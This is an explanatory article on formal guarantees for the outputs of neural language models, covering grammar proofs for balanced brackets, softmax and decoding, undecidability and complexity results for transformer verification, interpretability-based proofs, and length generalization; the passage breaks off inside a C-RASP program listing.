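# Formal guarantees for the outputs of neural language models

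## How does a proof about every string of a language work, and what changes with a neural generator?

A neural language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and a separate procedure picks one. People use these models to write prose and program code, and often want to know in advance what the outputs will be like. They can run the model many times and count the failures, or they can look for a formal guarantee, which is a statement about the outputs that comes with a mathematical proof and a list of the assumptions behind it.

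Proofs about every string are routine for some sources of text. Computer scientists describe the syntax of programming languages with grammars, which are small sets of rules. They can prove in a few lines that every text the rules produce has some property, even when there are infinitely many such texts, by going through the rules one at a time. A neural language model has no such rules, because it produces text using its weights, a long list of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the model predicted text well. The grammar proof is still the right place to start, because it shows exactly what a proof about a neural model has to do without.

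### A proof that goes through the rules

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and the empty string, written ε, has no symbols. A formal language is any set of strings over a fixed alphabet. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) build their account of language models on these textbook definitions in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*.

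A grammar defines a formal language by rules for building its strings. Take the alphabet with two symbols, `(` and `)`, and this grammar:

`A ::= (A) | AA | ε`

The letter A is a placeholder for a string still to come. The vertical bars separate three rules for replacing it: put a pair of brackets around a new A, write two A's side by side, or delete the A. A string belongs to the language if some sequence of replacements, a derivation, leads to it from a single A. One derivation of `(())()` is

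`A → AA → (A)A → ((A))A → (())A → (())(A) → (())()`

Every string in this language has equally many opening and closing brackets, and no prefix (initial stretch) has more closing brackets than opening ones. Structural induction proves this. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Recursive Data Types* (2015) divides the method into two parts, first showing that the simplest elements have the property and then that each way of building a new element from old ones preserves it.

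Let b(s) be the number of opening brackets in s minus the number of closing brackets. P(s) is the property that b(s) = 0 and b(p) ≥ 0 for every prefix p of s.

- `A ::= ε` produces the empty string. Its only prefix is itself, and b(ε) = 0, so P holds. This is the base case.
- `A ::= (A)` produces a string `(u)`, where u already has P. The new pair adds one bracket of each kind, so the balance is 1 + b(u) − 1 = 0. The empty prefix has balance 0. A prefix that stops inside u, or right at its end, is the new opening bracket plus some prefix p of u, so its balance is 1 + b(p), which is at least 1. The only prefix left is the whole string.
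- `A ::= AA` produces `uv`, where u and v both have P. The balance is 0 + 0 = 0. A prefix that stops inside u is a prefix of u, so its balance is at least 0. A longer one is all of u followed by a prefix p of v, with balance 0 + b(p) ≥ 0.

These three checks complete the proof because derivations are finite. University at Buffalo's *Structural Induction on CFGs* (2018) explains that if a string takes n steps to derive, the first step applies one rule and the remaining n − 1 derive the parts, so each part takes fewer than n steps. The proof has therefore already established the property for the parts when it considers the whole string.

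The proof also works in the forward direction, as in IIT Kharagpur's *Balanced Parentheses*, which uses the same grammar with square brackets. There P also applies to half-built strings, and leftover placeholders don't affect the balance. Deleting or doubling a placeholder leaves the brackets unchanged. Putting a pair of brackets around it raises the balance by 1 between them and changes nothing after them. So each replacement preserves P. If the grammar also had the rule `A ::= (A`, the check for that rule would fail, because the new string would have a balance of 1.

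A proof about a larger grammar may have to establish several properties at once. The Buffalo notes treat a grammar for strings of 0s and 1s with three placeholders, S, A and B. Proving that S yields equally many 0s and 1s also requires proving that A yields one extra 0 and B one extra 1. Somebody has to think of these additional claims, but the grammar at least shows that each placeholder needs one.

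The proof so far shows that every string the grammar produces has P. IIT Kharagpur's notes also prove that the grammar produces every string with P. If a shorter, non-empty prefix has balance 0, the string splits there into two shorter strings with P, and `AA` joins them. If there is no such prefix, the first and last brackets form a pair around a shorter string with P. P therefore describes the language exactly, which gives a simple test for membership. A program reads the string from left to right, adds 1 for each opening bracket, subtracts 1 for each closing one, and rejects the string if the count ever drops below zero or ends above it. A program like this, which always halts with a correct yes or no about a finished string, is a decidable check.

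The two directions are called soundness and completeness. A method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. In the Buffalo notes, which call a complete grammar "comprehensive", a grammar is sound for a target set when every string it derives is in that set. Their grammar `S ::= (S)S | ()` is sound for balanced strings but incomplete, since it cannot derive `()()`. Replacing `()` with ε makes it complete as well. A guarantee needs soundness, but its usefulness also depends on completeness, since a checker that rejects every string is sound but useless.

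### A generator with probabilities in place of rules

Mathematically, a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. A token is a short piece of text from a fixed, finite vocabulary, and its boundaries need not match those of words or program symbols. For example, in *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) examined several models' tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), and every one had separate single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses in a row. A model with such a tokenizer can therefore close four brackets in one step.

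The vocabulary also contains a special end-of-output token, and generation stops when it comes up. The probability of a complete output y₁y₂…y_T is then a product:

p(y₁…y_T) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_T | y₁…y_{T−1}) · p(end | y₁…y_T)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, including the prompt if there is one. Suppose a toy model writes `(` first with probability 0.9, then `)` with probability 0.8, then ends with probability 0.5. It produces `()` with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If it ends right after `(` with probability 0.001, it produces the unbalanced string `(` with probability 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. Because a language model assigns probabilities to strings instead of sorting them into members and non-members of a formal language, it is tricky to say which language the model recognizes, as *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as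 RNNs* (2024) notes.

Decoding turns these probabilities into an output. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

The product formula does not guarantee that an output ends. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a coin that is fair on the first toss but, once it lands heads, always lands heads again. Half of the probability then belongs to an endless sequence. Most neural models avoid this because their internal representation of the text stays within fixed bounds, which keeps the end token's probability at or above some fixed positive value at every step. Plain sampling therefore eventually stops with probability 1.

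A language model builds a string step by step, much like a derivation, but its steps don't always preserve P. The forward proof required every step from a half-built string with P to lead only to others with P, whereas a language model can append any token. After `()`, appending `)` breaks the prefix condition, and after `(`, the end token breaks the equal count. A well-trained model gives these continuations low probability, but that depends on its weights and can't be confirmed by checking three rules.

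Training a neural generator on correct examples does not guarantee that its outputs will be correct. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) analyzes the errors of a small model trained on a bracket grammar with several kinds of bracket. Even when the decoding procedure could reject tokens and back up a limited number of times, 225 mistakes remained. Of these, 222 were a wrong closing bracket and 3 were a premature end token, both of which a grammar makes impossible.

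Rai and colleagues studied how such errors arise in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The task was to close a nested expression in a line of code. All seven models were always right when the answer was one or two closing parentheses, but the GPT-2 models in the group were always wrong when it was four. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, picked the right answer almost every time, slightly more often than the full model, which averaged 96%. The model therefore contained something close to the correct rule, but its final scores add up contributions from many components, and less reliable ones could outweigh that head. A proof that the head was correct would therefore not have guaranteed the model's output.

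### Under plain sampling, any string can come out

There is a more basic obstacle, and it does not depend on how good the model is. The last stage of nearly every language model is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores x₁, …, x_n, one per token, into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(x_i / τ) / (exp(x₁ / τ) + … + exp(x_n / τ))

The temperature τ is a positive setting that makes the distribution flatter when high and more peaked when low. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has positive probability at every step. Only a score of minus infinity would give zero. The probability of a complete output is a product of finitely many of these positive probabilities, so every finite sequence of tokens followed by the end token has positive probability.

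Therefore, if even one string over the vocabulary violates a property, a plainly sampled softmax model can produce a violation. A universal guarantee that every possible output has the property is then false, so no proof technique can establish it.

The usual training objective also favours leaving a little probability on every word. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that the penalty for a word that occurs in the data is −log of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. As an idealization, they treat a trained model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform one.

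A positive probability can still be tiny. If the unbalanced outputs had a total probability of 10⁻³⁰, someone who drew a billion outputs a second for a billion years would probably never see one. A universal guarantee would still be false, as it is in the toy model, which is a good reason to want other kinds of guarantee.

### Rounding, truncation, greedy decoding and length caps

Real systems depart from plain sampling in ways that do remove some strings.

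Because computers round, a token whose score is far enough below the highest one gets probability zero in practice. Softmax programs usually subtract the highest score from all the others before taking exponentials, and in standard 32-bit arithmetic the exponential of a number below about −104 rounds to exactly zero. Some alternatives to softmax, such as sparsemax, produce true zeros by design, but they are much less common.

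Many systems deliberately truncate the next-token distribution. At each step, they keep an allowed set of tokens, set the probability of the rest to zero, and rescale what remains to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines a truncation rule more generally, as any function from next-token distributions to non-empty sets of tokens. The allowed set can change greatly from one prefix to the next. In the examples of Hewitt and colleagues, top-p sampling from GPT-2 allows over ten thousand continuations of "The", but with p = 0.95 it allows only one after "Donald", because "Trump" alone has probability 0.96. Because truncation rules select tokens by probability, most of them keep a wrong bracket that has a probability of 10%, and they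 may remove a correct but unusual token.

Greedy decoding is the most extreme form of truncation because it keeps only one token at each step, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) observes. Each prompt then has only one output (ties aside), and if that output ends, anyone can check it by running the model. Across all prompts, there are still far too many outputs to check this way.

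Some facts about greedy outputs follow from the weights alone. The final layer typically scores each token by multiplying a fixed vector for that token with a vector that represents the text so far. If one token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never be strictly the highest. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) describes a search for tokens that can never score highest, using linear programming, an exact method for systems of linear inequalities. The search covered 7 language models and 143 translation models, and assumed that each entry of the text vector lies between −100 and 100. It found such tokens in 13 of the translation models and none of the language models, and most of these tokens were rare or noisy vocabulary items. Such a result is a proof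 about every greedy output of a trained network, but it only rules out individual tokens, which is much less than proving that brackets match.

A cap on length makes the set of possible outputs finite, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of length 1,000, too many to check one by one. The cap can also cause violations. If it cuts the model off at `((()`, the output satisfies the prefix condition and is a viable prefix, meaning that some continuation, here `))`, would complete it. But the output violates the requirement that the counts of opening and closing parentheses be equal.

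With any of these changes, the positive-probability argument no longer rules out a universal guarantee. But the weights and decoding settings now determine which strings the model can produce, and no readable rule describes that set.

### The network is still a definite program

Even without such rules, formal verification applies in principle to neural networks. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that a network, like an ordinary program, carries out a precise sequence of instructions. Bollig illustrates the difficulty with two very small networks. The first has two inputs, three internal units and weights of 1, −1 and 0. It computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs, and the proof is one line of algebra. The second has the same layout but weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9,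 and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It looks like a slightly inaccurate maximum, but it is hard to say what function it computes, and therefore what to try to prove about it. Trained networks resemble the second one, but with billions of weights.

The old style of proof works again when people choose the weights themselves. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) studied recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. A softmax model gives every string positive probability, so they needed another definition of generating a language. They count a string as generated if every token in it, including the end token, has probability at least ε given the tokens before it. The network generates a language if, for some ε > 0, the generated strings are exactly the members of the language.

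They then constructed weights for the language of balanced strings with k kinds of bracket and nesting at most m deep, using 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m internal units. The units store the list of currently open brackets. An opening bracket adds an entry, the matching closing bracket removes it, and the proof shows that each step keeps the list correct. If someone samples from this network and discards every token with probability below ε, every string produced is guaranteed to belong to the language. The depth limit is necessary because d units of p bits each have at most 2^(dp) states, too few to track unlimited nesting.

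The proof about steps works for a neural generator when its internal state has a known meaning. Training does not give the state such a meaning. For some classes of network, no general algorithm can answer questions about all outputs.

### Four kinds of claim

People use "guarantee" for several different statements, and most of the confusion comes from their quantifiers. In the table, "specification" means a precise statement of the property an output must have.

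| Claim | What it states | Example with brackets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal guarantee | For every prompt, and every output the system can produce from it, the output meets the specification. | Every output of this system is balanced. |
| Certificate for one output | For this particular output, there is evidence that a sound checker accepts, so the output meets the specification. | Here is a derivation of `(())()`, so it is balanced. |
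| Probability bound | For a given prompt, or every prompt in a stated set, the probability of an output that violates the specification is at most ε. | For this prompt, unbalanced outputs have a total probability of at most 0.001. |
| Statistical guarantee | With confidence at least 1 − δ over the random choice of test cases, the rate of violations is at most ε. | All 1,000 sampled outputs were balanced, so with 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of outputs are unbalanced. |

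A certificate shows that one output meets the specification, regardless of where the output came from. It guarantees nothing about the model, whose next output might have no certificate. The universal statement is about the checker: for every output and every piece of evidence, if the checker accepts, the output meets the specification. Structural induction can be used to prove this because the checker is an ordinary program with readable rules.

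A probability bound depends on the model's actual distribution. The toy model above assigns probability 0.0009 to the string `(` alone, so any correct bound must be at least that large. Proving a bound requires accounting for the probability of outputs that nobody has looked at.

Testing adds a second source of chance to the statistical guarantee. If 0.3% or more of outputs were unbalanced, the probability of drawing 1,000 independent balanced samples in a row would be at most 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, which is where the 95% comes from. The calculation uses no information about the network, so it works for a model of any size or one whose weights are secret. But it applies only to outputs drawn in the same way as the test cases, so a different mix of prompts or a new temperature setting requires a new test.

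## Can a property of all outputs be decided from the network itself?

The verification problem is to write a program that reads a neural network's weights and a specification and decides whether the network meets the specification on every input. Plain sampling rules out most universal guarantees, so the problem matters mainly for systems that exclude some strings, such as those with greedy decoding, and for networks that output only yes or no.

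Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that usually encodes the token's position as well, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add to every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the two main types, encoders, which read a whole string and accept or reject it, and decoders, which generate text token by token and use masking to keep each position from using later ones. GPT, Claude and Gemini are decoders, but most theorems about verification concern encoders.

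*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) reduces many verification tasks to satisfiability, the question of whether an encoder accepts any string at all. Suppose an encoder should accept only strings in which every key is followed by a value. To verify this, one looks for a string that the encoder accepts even though a key in it has no value. If extra layers can check for the missing value, the enlarged encoder accepts exactly the strings that violate the property, so the property holds if it accepts none.

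### What undecidability means

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no single program halts with the right answer on every instance, though many instances may still be easy. For satisfiability, a program can try all strings in order of length and will eventually find one that the encoder accepts, if any exists. If none exists, the search never ends. Undecidability means that no method can always recognise this second case, which is the one a guarantee has to establish.

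People usually prove a problem undecidable by showing that its instances can encode another problem already known to be undecidable. Bollig does this for recurrent networks, using Post's correspondence problem. An instance of that problem gives every letter of an alphabet two codes made of 0s and 1s, and the task is to decide whether some string of letters has the same translation under both. The network stores each translation as a fraction p between 0 and 1, and replaces p with (u + p)/2 for each new bit u. Its output is exactly 1/2 when the two fractions are equal (a small change to the codes ensures that different translations give different fractions). An algorithm that could always decide whether some input produces 1/2 could therefore solve Post's problem. Each bit of the translation adds a binary digit to the fraction, so the construction depends on unlimited precision.

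For transformers, Sälzer and colleagues use a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tiles and rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The task is to fill a triangle of any size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, beginning and ending with specified tiles. Each row can record a running program's memory one step after the previous row, so a method for deciding whether each such puzzle can be solved would also decide whether any given program halts, which no method can do.

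Sälzer and colleagues represent a tiling as a string that lists the tiles row by row. For a given puzzle, they construct a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the strings that solve it. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column. In the third, three attention heads look up the previous tile, the next tile and the tile in the same column of the next row, and small networks check the rules. The last layer collects the results.

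The theorem covers encoders with "hardmax" attention, which splits all the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Their positional codes must also be able to express the position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. Satisfiability remains undecidable even if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the same holds for softmax attention, which real models use. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that softmax can imitate most kinds of hard attention with suitable positional codes, so it would be surprising if softmax alone made the problem easy.

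*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves an undecidability result even for very simple transformers that have neither positional codes nor masking. Transformers can test whether token counts satisfy a polynomial equation, and no program can decide in general whether such an equation has a solution in whole numbers.

None of this transfers automatically to decoders, which are strictly weaker than encoders at recognising languages if they answer immediately. But decoders can also write intermediate text before answering. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) points out that decoders can carry out any computation if they have unlimited room for this text. The halting problem then applies to them again.

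### Fixed precision and bounded length

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, b, so a number can take at most 2^b values. Sälzer and colleagues prove that this makes satisfiability decidable for encoders with softmax or hardmax attention and positional codes that repeat after some period. Because there are so few distinguishable values, a very long accepted string must contain a stretch that can be removed without changing the encoder's answer. So if the encoder accepts any string, it accepts one of length at most 2^poly(|T|), where poly is a fixed polynomial and |T| is the sum of the vocabulary size, the number of layers, the number of heads, the vector dimension, the period and b. Checking every string up to that length therefore decides whether the encoder accepts any string at all.

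That length is impractical for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the search would have to include strings of more than 10³⁰¹⁰³ tokens even if the polynomial were just |T|. Satisfiability is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a program can check evidence for a yes answer in exponential time. If the positional codes are arbitrary, it is also NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in that class. The known general methods for such problems take doubly exponential time.

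Masking can make such properties harder to decide. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each attention head picks a single position and may be masked so that it sees only earlier or only later ones. Such a transformer can implement a counter that runs from 0 to 2^(2^N) with a size polynomial in N, so the shortest string it accepts can be doubly exponentially long. Deciding whether it accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings. This means that both problems are among the hardest that can be solved with exponential memory.

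| Type of transformer | Arithmetic | Length of strings | Does it accept any string? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder, hardmax attention, expressive positional codes | Exact, or bits growing with log of length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Encoder, softmax or hardmax, periodic positional codes | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Encoder, arbitrary positional codes | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
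| Single-position attention, with masking allowed | Fixed, or exact fractions | Unlimited | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |
| Any computable encoder class that includes the first row | Any | At most n | Decidable, NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |

The last row is the closest to practice, because real models have a context window, a maximum length of text they can process. This limit leaves finitely many strings, so the problem is trivially decidable. Its complexity class depends on how we measure the size of the problem. If n itself counts towards the size, the problem is NP-complete, which means that checking a proposed violation is quick, but every known general method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. If only the number of digits in n counts, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

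Fixed precision is a realistic assumption, but rounding makes the value of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. The network is therefore a well-defined function only if that order is fixed, as Bergsträßer and colleagues explicitly require. With the order fixed, two fixed-precision transformers that agree on all strings up to some computable length agree on all longer strings too, as *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) establishes.

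### A hard class can contain easy networks

These theorems concern methods that must work for every network in a class, including networks built to encode tiling puzzles, so they don't settle the case of one trained model. For a single network and a single property, the answer is yes or no, and a proof specific to that network may be short, like the one-line proof that Bollig's small network computes a maximum. But the theorems give no reason to think that trained networks are easy cases.

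The theorems also allow for a verifier that is sound but incomplete, because such a verifier may return "unknown". Sälzer and colleagues note that existing verification methods for transformers are all incomplete. An incomplete verifier can be useful if it rarely returns "unknown" on the networks people care about, which can be tested experimentally.

### Why the proof has to look inside

A sound verifier that only runs the network, without using its weights, may have to try every permitted input before it can certify the network. If it has tried all but one and found no violation, a different network could still give the same answers on those inputs and fail on the last. The verifier can't tell the two networks apart, so it can't yet certify either. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states this as a lower bound: in the worst case, the number of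 queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ inputs of just ten tokens. Trying them all at a billion queries a second would take 10⁴¹ seconds, more than 10²³ times the age of the universe. Random testing gives statistical guarantees, but certainty about all inputs requires reasoning from the network's structure about many inputs at once.

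### Brackets and transformer programs

People have found such arguments for networks they designed themselves. One of Bollig's examples is a two-layer encoder that recognises exactly the balanced bracket strings. The first layer marks any position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, and the second checks that there are no marks and that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A string is balanced if and only if it meets both conditions, so the encoder is correct for strings of every length.

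The proof assumes exact arithmetic. The encoder can compare the counts by giving all positions so far equal attention and averaging +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one. A string of n brackets with one extra opening bracket then averages 1/n. If the computer rounds to 16 binary places, this average becomes zero once n exceeds 131,072, and the encoder can accept an unbalanced string. The proof also covers a recogniser with hand-picked weights, so it doesn't show what a trained generator writes.

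Jiang and colleagues automated this kind of proof. They work with C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. Its main operation counts the earlier positions that satisfy a condition. Their program for balanced brackets makes the same checks in four rules.

C-RASP programs can be translated into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and checked with Kind2, a model checker that can prove statements about every step of an endless stream of inputs. This method can prove that two C-RASP programs accept the same strings, or that one accepts only strings that the other accepts. If the claim is false, it can return a string as a counterexample. No such method can succeed on every program, because even whether a C-RASP program accepts any string at all is undecidable.

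In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave the system a correct program for each of 18 languages and had it search for a simpler equivalent. Each time Kind2 rejected a candidate, the system added the counterexample to the data guiding the search. Within 300 seconds, it found a simpler program and proved it equivalent on all strings for 15 of the 18 languages. The bracket language took 21 rounds, with about 28 seconds of search and 42 seconds of proof. When the search used labelled examples alone, it produced a bracket program that got 99.5% of held-out strings right, so verification caught errors that the examples had missed.

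Kind2 certifies the C-RASP program for inputs of unlimited length. But nobody can yet extend the guarantee to an ordinary trained transformer, because the known translations into C-RASP start from idealised ones.

### Replacing the network with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues try to derive a weighted automaton from the transformer. A weighted automaton is a finite-state machine with a number on each transition. It computes a string's weight by multiplying the numbers along each path that reads the string, then adding the products. Standard algorithms can often answer questions about weighted automata that are hard to answer about neural networks.

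The transformer has one layer, one softmax attention head and no positional codes. Softmax attention computes a weighted average. A recurrent network can compute the same average by keeping running totals of the weighted values and of the weights, then dividing the first total by the second at the end. But the weights depend on the last token, so a network reading left to right would need a separate pair of totals for each possible last token.

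The next step turns the recurrent network into an automaton. It builds a table with beginnings of strings as rows and endings as columns, where each entry is the network's output on the combined string. If the table has rank r, meaning that r rows generate all the others as weighted sums, an automaton with r states reproduces the network exactly on strings up to a chosen length θ. Otherwise the automaton only approximates the network, and the theory bounds the error. But the table has a row and a column for every string of up to θ tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and θ = 10 would give about 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer.

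They also propose an identity test, which draws samples from a model to decide whether its distribution is within ε of a given automaton's. The distance is the sum, over all strings, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. If the automaton never produced an unbalanced string and the true distance were at most ε, the model would produce an unbalanced string with probability at most ε/2.

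The theorem has two problems. First, the test would need on the order of 10⁴⁸ samples in the example above. Second, the theorem states that the test accepts at every distance below ε and rejects at every distance above it. No test can do this with finitely many samples, because they can't reliably distinguish distances just below ε from those just above it. The standard test that the theorem relies on allows either answer for distances between ε/3 and ε. A corrected theorem that allowed the same gap would still give a statistical guarantee, but the number of samples needed would limit it to tiny vocabularies and very short strings.

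### Proofs built from an account of the mechanism

The most direct evidence about trained weights comes from very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, one attention head and vectors of 32 numbers. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

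Their proofs have two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this type, returns a number no greater than the model's accuracy. The second is a run of that program on a particular model, which gives a proved lower bound on that model's accuracy. The simplest such program tries all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and returns the exact accuracy, using about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

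To do better, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times more weight for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. Because attention takes an average, they need to check only simplified inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For 5, 9, 2, 7, these use 9 and 7 with either 5 or 2. If the model is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it is right on the input itself. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%.

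Using more of the explanation shortened the proofs further but weakened the bounds. The best of the faster proofs certified about 70% with 2²¹ operations, and some variants certified only 0.0003%, even though the models are almost always right. The bounds weaken because the explanation leaves small errors in each part of the network, and a proof must allow for the worst possible combination of these errors unless it rules that combination out. Gross and colleagues found that this worst case can overstate the true error by orders of magnitude, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't accumulate.

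As a guarantee about outputs, this is a limit on the share of wrong answers when all inputs are equally likely. It applies to one output token on a task where correctness is exactly defined. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), Wu and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on group operations, a type of algebra problem.

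*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also outlines how to build such a proof in principle from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of simpler features. The same method would work for any model with a crosscoder. But the proof multiplies the error from each layer by a bound on how much the next layer can amplify it. If that bound were 3 in each of ten layers, the proof would have to allow for an initial error growing by a factor of about 59,000.

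In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give an algorithm that tries to prove that a model's output will be the same whatever string of up to n tokens follows a certain fixed text. Its running time grows roughly with n³, while the number of strings grows exponentially. They tested it on a single-layer transformer with most of the standard parts, including the normalisation and feed-forward components that Gross and colleagues left out. Insensitivity to the added text would be a fault in most applications, and proving it doesn't show whether the output is correct.

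### Why robustness verifiers do not transfer directly

Researchers have done a lot of work on verifying classifiers, especially image classifiers. They usually try to verify local robustness, which means that every input within a small distance r of a given input gets the same label. This problem is decidable and NP-complete for networks with a fixed number of inputs and simple activation functions. Jiang and colleagues mention a yearly competition between verification tools.

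The first difficulty is defining a small change to text. Text changes by whole tokens, so it has no equivalent of slightly changing a pixel. A verifier can allow small changes to a token's vector instead, but if no other token's vector lies within the allowed distance, the certificate covers no other text. A distance large enough to reach other tokens also includes many vectors that match no token, and the verifier has to account for the worst of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest measuring distance by the number of edits to the string, but say that the right definition of robustness for sequences is still an open question.

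One could also train the whole network so that small changes to its input vectors cause only small changes to its output. Agarwal and colleagues argue against this because the bounds again compound across layers and the constraint prevents attention from focusing sharply on one token, which many tasks require.

Generation adds a problem that classifiers don't have, because each token a decoder produces becomes part of its next input. If a verifier proves that two similar prompts lead to the same first token, it still needs a new proof for the second token, with a longer input. If it can't rule out a second candidate at some step, it has to follow both, and 20 such steps in a row give about a million continuations. With sampling, even a single prompt has many possible continuations. A perfectly robust model can also be wrong, since robustness only requires its answers to similar prompts to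 agree, not to be correct.

Some local methods work on larger models by certifying less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes certificates for pretrained transformers that hold throughout a bounded neighbourhood of one input. They establish facts about individual attention heads, such as that the same few tokens keep receiving the most attention. This can confirm that a mechanism found on one example persists under small changes, but the certificate covers only the attention pattern, so the model's text could still violate a specification.

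## Does correctness on short inputs carry over to longer ones?

Nobody can test a network on every input, but testing it on every short one can be easy. There are only 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 brackets, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. Even if the network correctly classifies each one as balanced or unbalanced, that doesn't prove it has learned the rule and will be right on strings of any length. When a model learns from inputs up to some length and is also right on longer ones, researchers call this length generalization. It also matters for generators, because their input grows with every token they write.

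This argument has a base case but no inductive step. In the grammar proof, each rule carried the property from the parts of a string to the whole. Here, correctness at length 20 doesn't imply correctness at length 21. For example, suppose a program counts open brackets only up to 10 and ignores any further opening brackets until the count drops. It classifies every string of up to 20 brackets correctly, but at length 21 it wrongly accepts eleven opening brackets followed by ten closing ones.

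A limit on the complexity of the model can supply the missing step.

### How long is long enough?

The simplest case is a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of its c states it is in. An automaton for brackets nested at most four deep needs six states, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to 4 and one for strings that have already broken a rule. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) show in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that if two automata with at most c states each agree on all strings of length up to 2c − 2, they agree on all strings.

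The standard argument for this bound sorts the states of both automata, at most 2c in total, into groups. It starts with at most two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. The first round splits these groups so that two states stay together only if they also give the same answers after one more symbol, the second does the same for up to two more symbols, and so on. Once a round splits no group, no later round can. There can be at most 2c groups, so at most 2c − 2 rounds split a group. If the two starting states are still in the same group after those rounds, the automata give the same answers on inputs of any length.

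With six states, 2c − 2 is 10, and there are 2,047 bracket strings of length up to 10. If an automaton is right on all of them, it is right at every length, provided we know that it has at most six states. If we don't know that, the test proves nothing about longer strings, because a larger automaton could be right up to length 10 and reject everything longer.

Chen and colleagues generalize this idea to any class of hypotheses, meaning possible rules for classifying strings, in which each hypothesis is assigned a size. The length complexity at size c is the smallest n such that if two hypotheses of size at most c agree on all strings of length up to n, they agree on all strings. Such an n always exists because there are only finitely many hypotheses of each size, and any two that differ must differ on some string.

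A guarantee also requires knowing n or an upper bound on it. For context-free grammars, which are used to describe programming languages, Chen and colleagues prove that no program can compute such a bound from the size of the grammar. If one could, it would be possible to decide whether any two grammars describe the same language by comparing them on all strings up to the bound, and that problem is undecidable. Conversely, if a program can decide whether two hypotheses are equivalent, it can go through all pairs up to a given size, discard the equivalent ones, and find the shortest string that separates each remaining pair. The longest of these strings gives the length complexity. So a computable bound exists exactly when equivalence is decidable.

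### A counting program for nested brackets

To apply this to transformers, we need a class of hypotheses that matches what they can compute. C-RASP, the small counting language in which Jiang and colleagues verified their programs, is a good candidate. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a C-RASP program for brackets nested at most four deep. In the version below, `open` and `close` count the opening and closing brackets up to the current position.

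```
lower   := open − close ≥ 0
upper   := open − close ≤ 4
bounded := lower and upper
always  := bounded is true at every position so far
equal   := open = close
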